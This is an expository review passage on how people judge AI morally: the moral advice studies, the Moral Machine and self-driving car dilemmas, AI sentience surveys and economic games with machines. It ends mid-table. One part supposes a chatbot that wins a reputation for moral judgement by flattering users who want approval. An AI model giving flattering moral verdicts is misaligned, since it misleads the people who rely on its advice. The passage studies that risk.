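The assumption that a more intelligent AI has better motives may often be right in practice. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they credit this mainly to deliberate safety training. Someone who relies on the assumption could therefore be badly wrong about a capable model without that training. Making OmegaAI more intelligent raised people's trust in it but didn't make it seem less dangerous, so they do seem to sense some risk.

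*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that how intelligent an artificial agent seems influences people's decisions about whether to follow its ethical recommendations, and that its voice can contribute to how intelligent it seems.

### How far does advice move people?

A common way to score the advice-taking tasks described earlier is the *weight on advice*:

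weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose the woman with the unfaithful brother-in-law rates telling her sister at 30 on a scale from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly right). The AI recommends 90, and she moves to 45. Her weight on advice is (45 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way to the AI's rating. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. The formula doesn't work if her first rating is the same as the AI's, because it would then divide by zero.

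Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, used a simpler design that didn't ask participants for a first opinion. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times, in different words, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each American participant one of six such answers, followed by one of the two trolley dilemmas described earlier (diverting the trolley or pushing someone off a bridge).

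People who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who had read an argument against it. In the bridge dilemma, most people agreed with whichever argument they had read. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the argument to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". Telling people that advice comes from a bot may therefore do little to protect them from bad advice.

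Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The group's answers show that many of them were wrong, though some were surely right. Participants received one of the two kinds of advice at random, so the judgements they said they would have made without it should have been similar in both groups. Instead, those judgements leaned towards the advice they had read. Participants were a little more realistic about others, as only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same without advice.

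These results come from only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited. As planned, Krügel and colleagues excluded everyone who couldn't correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who remember advice may be the ones who took it most seriously, so the effect on a typical user could be smaller. Every participant received advice, so we can't tell whether the arguments for the sacrifice or those against it changed people's minds more.

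Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice also influences decisions beyond trolley problems, including some unrelated to morality. In two studies with 1,925 people, it affected decisions about as much as expert advice did. But it didn't affect every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly hard to change.

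Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. A company that only surveyed its users about trust would therefore underestimate how much its chatbot affects their moral views.

### Trust, persuasion or permission?

There is fairly strong evidence that people can follow an AI's moral advice without much trust in AI. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment and the cross-cultural study, people mostly didn't follow human advisers more than AI, as we would expect if they followed advice because of moral trust, meaning confidence that the adviser is ethical and sincere. Ikeda also found that how much the advice influenced people was unrelated to their trust in AI. People may still trust a particular answer, since someone who distrusts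 chatbots in general may think that this one has understood her problem.

People may instead find the text persuasive whoever wrote it, which would explain why the source made so little difference. Everett and colleagues note that researchers often describe changes of mind after AI advice as persuasion rather than trust. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, points out in Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also convince people that its advice is good. High ratings and strong influence might then both come from fluent writing.

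But well-written arguments can't be the whole explanation. Krügel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people readily followed moral advice from a bot that gave no reasons, even when there were warning signs about the bot. A recommendation alone can apparently be enough, perhaps because people who are unsure treat it as a second opinion. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some people only a verdict and others the same verdict with an argument, then compare how much weight each group gives the advice.

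People may also ask for advice because they want approval for something questionable they have half decided to do. Ikeda found that people with a greater fear of being wrong were more influenced by both ChatGPT and experts. This is consistent with wanting approval, but such people may simply want to get the answer right. Myers and Everett's participants blamed people more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. An AI's advice would therefore be a poor excuse to give others, though it could still help someone excuse the act to herself.

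Comparing flattering and candid advice would be a better test. Suppose a man has missed a friend's wedding to go on holiday and asks whether he did wrong. One chatbot tells him he was right to put himself first, and another tells him he owes his friend an apology. If he rates the flattering chatbot as more moral, while people with no stake in the matter prefer the candid one, he probably favours it because it gave the verdict he wanted. This would show whether an AI can gain a reputation for good moral judgement by telling users they are right. That seems plausible, because agreement with the advice strongly predicted trust in both of Myers and Everett's studies on advice.

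The blind comparisons can't settle this, because participants judged acts and dilemmas that weren't their own. Flattery can't easily explain why they liked the AI's answers, but their ratings are also little evidence of how people judge advice on their own behaviour. Real users can also ask again, which participants in these experiments couldn't do. In December 2022, ChatGPT gave opposite answers to the same moral question when Krügel and colleagues reworded it, so a user who wanted permission might have got it on a second try.

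## What do people want a machine to do in a moral dilemma?

Most research on this question is about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. People broadly agree that such a car should save humans before animals and more lives before fewer. Their answers are less consistent on whether it should favour its own passengers and whether a child's life should count for more than an old person's.

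### A car that would kill its owner

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online studies with 1,928 Americans from Mechanical Turk. In the first study, 76% of people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many people the sacrifice would save, and averaged 23% when it would save one pedestrian.

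People were less keen to own such a car. In the third study, 259 people imagined being in the car with someone else, such as a family member. Those who imagined a family member still rated the sacrifice as fairly moral, at about 60 out of 100. But the median rating for likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise deaths, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth study, people gave the self-sacrificing program as many points for use in other people's cars as for morality, but fewer as something to buy.

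This is a *social dilemma*, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents who each own a car, and ten times a year one of the cars has to kill either its owner or ten pedestrians from the town. The table shows one resident's approximate risk of dying this way in a year.

| | Her car protects her | Her car minimises deaths |
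|---|---|---|
| All other cars minimise deaths | 0% | 1% |
| All other cars protect their owners | 10% | 11% |

A person is safer in a car that protects her, whatever her neighbours do. But if everyone chooses such a car, they each face a 10% risk instead of 1%.

A government could solve the problem by requiring all cars to minimise deaths, much as some require children to be vaccinated before starting school. Participants disliked this idea, and their average agreement with the law was about 40 out of 100 even when it would save ten pedestrians. In the sixth study, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it puts people off cars that crash less often than human drivers.

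These figures may exaggerate the problem. Participants rated the cars just after imagining their own deaths, and sometimes their child's, in a kind of crash few drivers will ever experience. Actual buyers may think more about the price. Some participants may also have disliked government regulation of cars in general. The researchers say the gap reflects opinion at the start of a new debate and may not last.

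### Thirteen crashes at a time

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a game-like website to study nine choices a self-driving car might face, including whether to protect its passengers. Users saw drawings of a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups should die. In one scene, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside.

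Six of the nine factors concerned who was in each group: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

The website showed scenes in sessions of 13. Twelve tested the first six factors, two scenes for each, and one was entirely random. To create a scene about age, the software drew between one and five pairs of characters of the same sex but different ages, such as a girl and an old woman. It put the younger ones on one side and the older ones on the other. For a scene about numbers, it put the same characters on both sides and then added more characters to one side. It set the remaining three factors at random. With 20 types of character, including a baby, a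 doctor, a criminal and a cat, there were about 26 million possible scenes.

An ordinary survey could never have covered so many dilemmas, but the website went viral, and 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions on it between June 2016 and December 2017.

The users chose to take part, and they weren't typical of the public. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave personal details, only 27% were women. Most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. To test whether this affected the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the choice between passengers and pedestrians. However, reweighting can't correct for other ways in which people who visit a website about fatal crashes may differ from the public.

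### How to read an effect

Awad and colleagues measured each factor by its average marginal component effect, introduced earlier. Here, this is the share of cases in which users spared the group with a trait, minus the share in which they spared the group with the opposite trait. Suppose users judge 1,000 scenes about age, and spare the younger group in 745 of them and the older group in 255. The effect of age is then

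745/1,000 − 255/1,000 = 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49.

This was the actual effect of age in the experiment. It means users spared the younger group about three times as often as the older one, not that 49% of people favour the young. An effect of 0 would mean users spared both groups equally often.

The result depends on the mix of scenes. If users spared the young in 80% of scenes without traffic signals, 90% of scenes where the young cross legally and 50% of scenes where they cross illegally, an equal mix of the three would give an average of 73% and an effect of about 0.47. If the young crossed illegally in every scene, the effect would be zero. The website showed scenes without signals more often than the others, so the researchers reweighted the answers. But they couldn't match the mix to real roads, because nobody knows how often each situation occurs there.

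The design also affects how the factors compare. In scenes about age, a younger group always faced an older one. If half of these scenes had shown two groups of the same age, the effect of age would have been about half as large. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that adding such scenes for the other personal traits too would have made crossing legally seem more important. The evidence that users favour the young is therefore stronger than the evidence that they care more about age than about whether people cross legally.

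### Whom people spared

The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for more lives fits the experiments described earlier, in which people blamed a robot for not sacrificing one person to save several. Users had weaker preferences for sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally, people of higher status (executives rather than homeless people), fit people and women. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for staying on course over swerving. Its effect was 0.06, which means users chose to stay on course about 53% of the time.

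When Awad and colleagues compared single characters, users were most likely to spare a baby, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

Users' characteristics made little difference. The researchers compared 492,921 people who completed a survey by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and no group reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women spared female characters more often than male ones, though the preference was stronger among women.

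### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 users. An algorithm then merged the most similar countries step by step until they formed three large groups. The Western group contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence.

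Users in the Eastern group had a weaker preference for the young and for people of high status. Those in the Southern group had stronger preferences for the young, people of high status, women and fit people, but a weaker preference for humans over pets. The three groups had similar preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who obeyed the law. The groups mostly favoured the same sides, but to different degrees.

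Several national traits went with these preferences, with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.5:

| Countries with … | Users had a stronger preference for … |
|---|---|
| A more individualistic culture | More lives over fewer, and the young over the old |
| Higher incomes and stronger rule of law | Pedestrians who cross legally |
| More economic inequality | People of high status |
| Better health and survival for women, relative to men | Women over men |

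Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weak institutions are more forgiving of pedestrians who cross illegally because they are more used to seeing others break rules. That is plausible, but the country comparisons have the weaknesses discussed earlier. People who find a game about self-driving cars, first offered in English and later translated, may be less typical of their country in Pakistan than in Canada. The number of users per country also ranged from 101 to 448,125, so some national results are much less precise than others.

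The researchers argue that the results are reliable because the groups resemble an independent map of the world's cultures. Chance would be unlikely to produce that resemblance, though biased samples might. Translation doesn't seem to explain the groups, because they also appeared among users who looked only at the pictures.

### The missing third option

Users of the Moral Machine had to choose which group to save, so they couldn't say that a car should ignore who people are. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the American and British populations. About half had to choose between two options, such as a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The others had a third option, which in this example was to treat men's and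 women's lives equally.

Without the third option, equal treatment, people answered much as the Moral Machine's users had, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. This usefully replicates the earlier result in a more representative sample. With the third option, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted it to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except the number of lives.

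Even a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice, as with the choice between a doctor and a computer. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, although one could equally describe the third as killing children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried to address this in a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the trait. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status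 (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted to spare people who obeyed the law, and on half of the questions the share who chose equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

Awad and colleagues also argue that users who wanted a car to be blind to age could have ignored age when they chose, for example by always letting the car stay on course. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero. But it is a lot to expect users to work out such a strategy to express a view that the website didn't offer them.

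The reply's better evidence comes from sliders that users could set after their 13 choices. The middle of each slider meant treating both sides equally, and 585,531 people moved at least one slider. The most common setting was the middle for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians. Users also set status to the middle, although they had favoured people of high status in the scenes. Most still leaned towards humans, more lives, the young and people who obey the law.

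Both teams' data therefore suggest that people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or status. They conflict on age, and both methods have flaws. The sliders had no label at the midpoint, and each started at an estimate based on the user's own choices, which may have influenced where people left it. "Treat equally" sounds better than any option that mentions killing. But even if that wording accounted for 27 points of the 80% who wanted children and the elderly treated equally, about half of the people would still want it. Opinion on age is probably more divided than the Moral Machine's 0.49 suggests.

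### Risks instead of certain deaths

The Moral Machine's scenarios specify with certainty who is in front of the car and who will die, but on real roads both are uncertain. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a car that can avoid a motorcyclist by driving into a wall, which its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider is to survive a collision. Suppose the rider would have a 60% chance of dying if hit, and the passenger a 10% chance if the car drove into the wall. Driving into the wall minimises expected deaths, but it puts the passenger in danger to protect someone else. People who think that both lives have equal value could reasonably disagree about how much risk the passenger should accept.

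Uncertainty also complicates a preference for the young. If a car's sensors indicate only a 70% chance that a figure by the road is a child, a rule that favours children has to specify how much weight to give that chance. Users of the Moral Machine did not have to consider this uncertainty.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are technologically unrealistic, but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. They also argue that programmers need a rule for dilemmas even if they are rare. This is a good answer to people who dismiss the experiment because such crashes seldom happen, but it doesn't help much with ordinary driving, in which a car constantly distributes small risks. People may not judge a one-in-a-million risk of death in the same way as a certain death.

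In their 2023 review, Bonnefon and colleagues say more realistic experiments would vary the probability of a collision, and cite one by Krügel and Uhl. Some newer designs also move away from the original scenes. *Goodness behind a wheel* studies moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* describes an experiment in which 89 people chose between outcomes that differed in six ways: physical harm, psychological damage, legality, moral responsibility, environmental harm and "fair innings" (roughly, the idea that everyone deserves a chance at a full life).

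Physical harm tended to dominate people's choices, so the researchers separated critical from less critical situations to see whether anything else mattered. All six features affected people's choices, with physical and psychological harm counting most. The sample was far too small to show what the public wants, but the experiment suggests that a car's priorities in minor incidents may need separate study, because choices about who dies can obscure people's other concerns.

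### In the car, on the road or neither

The Moral Machine asked what the car should do, which invites people to judge as bystanders. They may answer differently as passengers or, as Bonnefon and colleagues add in their review, as other road users. The 2015 studies suggest that perspective affects what people want for themselves more than what they think is right, although the sacrifice seemed less moral to participants who imagined a relative in the car than to those who imagined being alone.

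A person's job may have a similar effect. The review cites research in which experts from the self-driving car industry favoured saving passengers more strongly than the public did, possibly because they feel a duty to their customers.

Some researchers try to remove self-interest by asking people to choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which person in the story they will be. Suppose a car must kill either one passenger or ten pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the eleven. You have a 10 in 11 chance of dying if the car protects its passenger, and a 1 in 11 chance if it minimises deaths. Even a selfish person should prefer the car that minimises deaths, so the conflict in the earlier table disappears.

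The method shows which rule people would accept if they had no special interest to defend, but it doesn't predict which car they will buy, because buyers know they will be inside it. It also assumes everyone shares the risks equally, but people who can't afford a self-driving car will face only the risks of being outside one.

People also have no time to reflect in a crash. *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference* describes an experiment designed to test whether this affects their decisions. Participants imagine being the passenger and decide whether the car should sacrifice them to save three people crossing the road. Some have at most seven seconds to answer and others have to wait at least a minute. A car's programmers have months to decide, so if the answers differ, there is a good case for giving more weight to the slower ones.

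### Choosing at the wheel

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had people drive a virtual car and decide which figures to hit. Some scenes included people on a pavement, and in others drivers could sacrifice themselves. Participants generally spared as many figures as possible, and other features of the scenes had limited influence.

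People's behaviour in the simulator agrees with what people say in surveys about the number of lives. This makes it less likely that survey respondents say they prefer saving more people only because it sounds good. But sacrificing oneself is easier in a simulator, where nobody's life is at risk. The experiment also measured what people do as drivers, which may differ from what they want a car to do for them.

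### What the rules say

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) considered these questions before the Moral Machine's results appeared, and published 20 rules in June 2017. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The table compares the rules with the choices of the Moral Machine's users.

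| Choice | Moral Machine users | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Strongly favoured humans | Cars must accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people |
| More or fewer people | Strongly favoured more | Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable" |
| Young or old | Strongly favoured the young | No distinction by age |
| Women or men, fit or unfit | Favoured women and fit people, less strongly | No distinction by gender or by physical or mental constitution |
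| Passengers or pedestrians | Slightly favoured pedestrians | People who create a risk on the road must not sacrifice people who had no part in it |

The commission is more cautious than the public about deciding by the number of victims. It allows programming that reduces injuries overall but forbids offsetting one victim against another. A carmaker could therefore program its cars to brake in a way that usually hurts fewer people, but it is much less clear that the rules would let a car deliberately kill one person to save three. The members also couldn't agree on whether a car should save its passengers or other road users, according to Bonnefon and colleagues' review.

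The commission's reasoning rests partly on when the decision is made. Under German law, a driver acts unlawfully if he kills one person to save several, but a court may later decide that he wasn't culpable in the circumstances. A programmer has to decide in advance, for situations she hasn't seen. The commission thought no general instruction could replace that kind of case-by-case judgement, and wanted developers to concentrate on preventing dilemmas.

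The clearest conflict with the Moral Machine is over age. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public on this, but warn them to expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results make the conflict look smaller, since most of their participants chose the commission's answer when it was offered. These results are compatible with a backlash, because people may sincerely support equal treatment in a survey and still be furious when a car kills a particular child.

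The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles are similar to the German commission's. When a car can't avoid endangering someone's life, its software must not weigh people by personal characteristics, but it should take into account how vulnerable the road users are. A car may therefore be able to protect a cyclist more than a lorry driver because a collision would hurt the cyclist more, without judging whose life is worth more.

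The EU rules also forbid cars to put the lives of people inside above those of people outside. This rules out the car that Americans in the 2015 studies preferred for themselves, which would protect its passengers no matter how many pedestrians died. The rules don't require the car they were reluctant to buy, which would kill a passenger whenever this would save more people, because a car can treat both groups' lives as equally important without doing that.

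## Do people think an AI can be wronged?

Most Americans say a sentient AI, one that can feel things such as pleasure and pain, would deserve respect. Far fewer think AI should have legal rights, and about one in six believe any current AI is sentient. Support for treating a sentient AI well has fallen since 2021, while fear of AI has grown.

### Five rounds of the same survey

These figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, has asked the same 86 questions of more than 1,000 American adults in each of five years, most recently in November 2026. The table uses results from *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026), *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault,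 2026), and an earlier report on the survey.

| Share of Americans who … | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Think some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Think sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |
| Think sentient machines will harm humans | 69% | 82% |

In 2026, 31% supported legal rights for AI, 37% wanted to include AI in humanity's "moral circle", and 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. If nearly the same people answered the questions about respect and subservience, at least 49% must have said that a sentient AI deserves respect and also that it should be subservient. These views can be consistent, since people can respect a guide dog and still expect it to obey.

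The fall in moral concern is odd because the questions about respect and welfare are about AIs that *are* sentient. Someone who decides that ChatGPT feels nothing has no reason to change her mind about how to treat an AI that does have feelings. The share of people who thought AI had feelings was higher in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 it had dropped back to the 2021 level. Support for respect and welfare standards fell below its 2021 level, so changing beliefs about AI's feelings can't easily explain the fall.

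Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, thinks people are reacting against sentient AIs as if they already existed. Her colleague Jacy Reese Anthis told Gault that AI has become "a personal and political issue", with complaints about data centres, lost jobs and low-quality AI content. Respondents asked about a hypothetical machine may therefore be giving their opinion of today's AI industry.

The results also depend on who answers. The AIMS team recruits from survey panels and matches its samples to the census by age, sex, region, race, education and income. In late 2024, it also gave the survey to 1,510 people on Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two samples differed on 82% of the questions. On Prolific, 11% thought sentient AIs already existed, compared with 17% in the main sample, and 57% supported a ban, compared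 with 66%. The Prolific sample also showed less moral concern for AI. Its members were more liberal and had more experience with AI, but the measured differences between the samples explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Many experiments on AI use Prolific, so they may understate the wider public's moral concern for AI.

### A small chance of an inner life

People can answer a yes-or-no question while being very unsure. In the main AIMS sample in 2024, 38% weren't sure whether sentient AIs existed. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities instead in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as having a viewpoint of one's own, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain.

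| Median estimate of the chance that AI has subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

Differences in how the question is asked may help to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that only 10% of people in the 2023 AIMS survey thought ChatGPT was sentient. But *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that in a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, most American participants attributed at least some conscious experience to such chatbots, and those more familiar with AI attributed more. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot feels something will probably answer "no" when asked whether it is sentient. On a graded scale, the same person may choose a point slightly above zero, and researchers can then count that person among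 those who see at least some consciousness in it.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%. By that standard, a typical respondent wouldn't yet give an AI any moral consideration, and might not in 2100 either.

People were more willing to give an AI duties than rights, even if they were confident that it had experiences. A strong majority thought that such an AI should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. More people agreed than disagreed that it should have some protections, such as legal protection. Support was lowest for freedoms such as voting and citizenship. People were much less willing to protect such an AI than to protect animals or the environment, and gave it about the same priority as businesses.

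Support for a ban varies greatly between surveys. Only 31% of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. The AIMS figure later that year was 66%, but it leaves out people who had no opinion. If we also leave out people who took neither side in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, support rises to 31 / (31 + 41) = 43%, still far lower. The wording probably matters too. AIMS asked about "sentience", which may remind people of killer robots in films, while "subjective experience" sounds academic.

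### What raises concern and what raises fear

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people judged a chatbot's consciousness more by its self-reflection and displays of emotion than by how much it seemed to know. People also interpreted the same cue in opposite ways. When a chatbot talks about its sadness, one user may conclude that it has feelings and another that someone has programmed it to manipulate her.

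In stories about AI, machines that feel usually also act on their own, so it is hard to know which quality people respond to. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four vignette experiments with 2,702 people that separated the two. The vignettes described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither, so the researchers could measure the effect of each quality while the other stayed the same.

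| Reaction | Describing the AI as autonomous | Describing the AI as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Moral consideration for AI in general | Increased it | Increased it more |
| Perceived threat from AI in general | Increased it | Inconsistent effect |
| Support for AI policies | No effect | Inconsistent effect |

People therefore seem to care about an AI mainly because it might feel, and to fear it mainly because it might act on its own. Participants also thought the sentient AI was more autonomous, but this is unlikely to explain their extra concern for it, since describing an AI as autonomous increased concern less than describing it as sentient did.

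The experiments suggest that fear of AI has grown since 2021 partly because companies have released agents that carry out long tasks without supervision. They don't explain why concern for AI has fallen, because both descriptions increased it. Something else must have outweighed any such effect, perhaps the anger about jobs and data centres that Anthis mentions.

Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research on other features of AI, which found that a humanlike body, displays of emotion and helpful behaviour towards others all increased moral consideration. In another study, people found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could do only one. A company that wanted people to be kind to its robot might therefore give it a face and a gentle manner, but avoid mentioning how independently it can act.

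### Lying to an AI and switching it off

Eriksson and colleagues' study of 100 uses of AI, described earlier, included 20 items about how people treat AI. Only about 70 people rated each item. The table shows some of the average ratings, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

| Treatment of an AI | Acceptability | Called it risky | Called it dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 0% | 1% |
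| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing | 5.24 | 29% | 17% |
| Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 | 15% | 14% |
| Lying to one's AI assistant about one's preferences | 3.89 | 21% | 71% |
| Treating an AI with humanlike intelligence as property | 3.65 | 28% | 28% |
| Being consistently rude to a voice assistant | 2.82 | 20% | 28% |
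| Forcing one's AI to do tasks it was programmed to refuse | 2.64 | 56% | 62% |
| Deceiving an AI about its intended use during development | 2.44 | 59% | 78% |
| Forcing an AI beyond its safety limits | 1.61 | 93% | 62% |

People object to a company lying to an AI but not to a company ending its existence, which would be strange if they thought an AI could be wronged. Eriksson and colleagues called this a paradox in an early version of their paper. In the version published in 2026, they argue that people are being consistent, because they are judging the human act rather than the AI's status. On this view, people regard lying and coercion as bad behaviour no matter who is lied to or coerced, but see switching off a machine as a legitimate use of control.

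The ratings for rudeness support this explanation. Probably few people believe that a voice assistant such as Siri has feelings to hurt, and only 20% of respondents called being rude to one risky. But respondents found it much less acceptable than deleting an AI companion that begs for its life. They may think that rudeness is unpleasant in itself, or that someone who regularly insults Siri will start to treat people the same way.

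The evidence on deception and coercion is weaker. Forcing an AI beyond its safety limits could injure someone, and 93% of people called it risky. A company that deceives an AI about its intended use may be planning something the AI would otherwise refuse to help with. People could object to these acts because they endanger humans, without thinking that an AI can be wronged or that lying to a machine is bad in itself. A private lie about the user's own preferences received an average rating of 3.89, almost neutral. This was still lower than the rating for deleting the companion, so people may have a weak objection to lying itself.

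The rival explanation, that people are confused about what an AI is, has a bigger problem. The two AIs in the table that ask to go on existing only claim to be conscious or have feelings. Most Americans don't think any current AI is sentient, and a participant who doesn't believe these claims can approve of switching the AIs off without contradicting herself. She might answer very differently about an AI that really was conscious.

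One item fits neither explanation well. People leaned slightly against treating a highly intelligent AI as property "to be bought, sold, or discarded at will". If they saw ending an AI as just legitimate control, they should have accepted discarding it. Perhaps "at will" suggests carelessness, or "human-like intelligence" makes some people think the AI has interests of its own.

Eriksson and colleagues' data can't show whether people judge only the human act or also care about what happens to the AI, because the five qualities participants could tick for each act didn't include harm to the AI. A better experiment would describe an AI as either conscious or not, and have its owner either lie to it or delete it. If people judge only the human act, the AI's consciousness should make no difference. They must also care about what happens to the AI if they find deletion much less acceptable when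 it is conscious. The experiment would also recruit beyond Prolific, where Eriksson and colleagues found their participants, because people there seem to care less about AI than other Americans do.

### Sharing money with a machine

Economic games, unlike surveys, can show whether people will give anything up for a machine, because being kind costs the players money. Bonnefon and colleagues collected results from several games in which people played once with either a human or a machine.

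| Game | What researchers measured | With a human | With a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Share of players who repaid the other's trust | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Share who cooperated, although betraying the other player pays more | 49% | 36% |
| Dictator game | Share of their money that people gave to a partner who had no say | 39% | 16% |
| Public-goods game | Share of their money that people put into a common pot | 55% | 40% |

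Bonnefon and colleagues call this gap the "machine penalty". Players in the first two games seem to have been more willing to take advantage of a machine than of a human. They expected both to cooperate equally, so distrust alone doesn't explain the gap. In a 50-round prisoner's dilemma, pairs of human players who each believed the other was a machine cooperated less than pairs who knew they were both human, and the gap stayed about the same throughout.

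Making a machine more humanlike increases the moral consideration that people express for it, but does little to improve how they treat it. In one study with 80 robot faces, people cooperated least with faces about two-thirds of the way from machine to human, probably because they found them creepy. This reluctance to cooperate disappeared when machines pretended to be people, but most codes of AI ethics forbid that.

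Since machines have no use for money, it is hard to tell how much of the penalty reflects a low opinion of them. Bonnefon and colleagues compare splitting money with a machine to splitting it with a tree. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the gap in generosity shrank by more than half when another participant would receive the machine's earnings. Players were presumably thinking of that person, so even when people are generous to a machine, it may not be for the machine's sake.

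The games also measure something different from the surveys. A player who keeps her money from a simple program can still believe that a sentient AI would deserve respect. Everyday manners are closer to what the surveys measure, and people are friendlier to AI in daily life than in the games. Of the 100 items in Eriksson and colleagues' study, thanking an AI and apologising to one were among the five that participants reported the most experience with. But politeness costs no money and may only be a habit.

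People also react when they see someone mistreat a robot. Bonnefon and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers showed physical signs of discomfort while watching someone punch and choke a robot baby dinosaur. In another, volunteers were likely to intervene when a member of the research team, posing as a participant, insulted a robot and roughed it up. The violence itself may have upset the volunteers, much as Eriksson and colleagues think people object to the act of lying. That explanation is less convincing for an experiment in which people hesitated to knock over a tower of blocks that a robot had built and acted as if it cared about. Knocking over blocks isn't cruel in itself, so people seem to have hesitated because of what the robot appeared to want.

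## Do judgements change once AI is in use?

Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2021, and so have people in many other countries. In the United States, nearly all the increase came within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots. It is harder to tell whether using AI changes anyone's mind, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

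### Before and after ChatGPT

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
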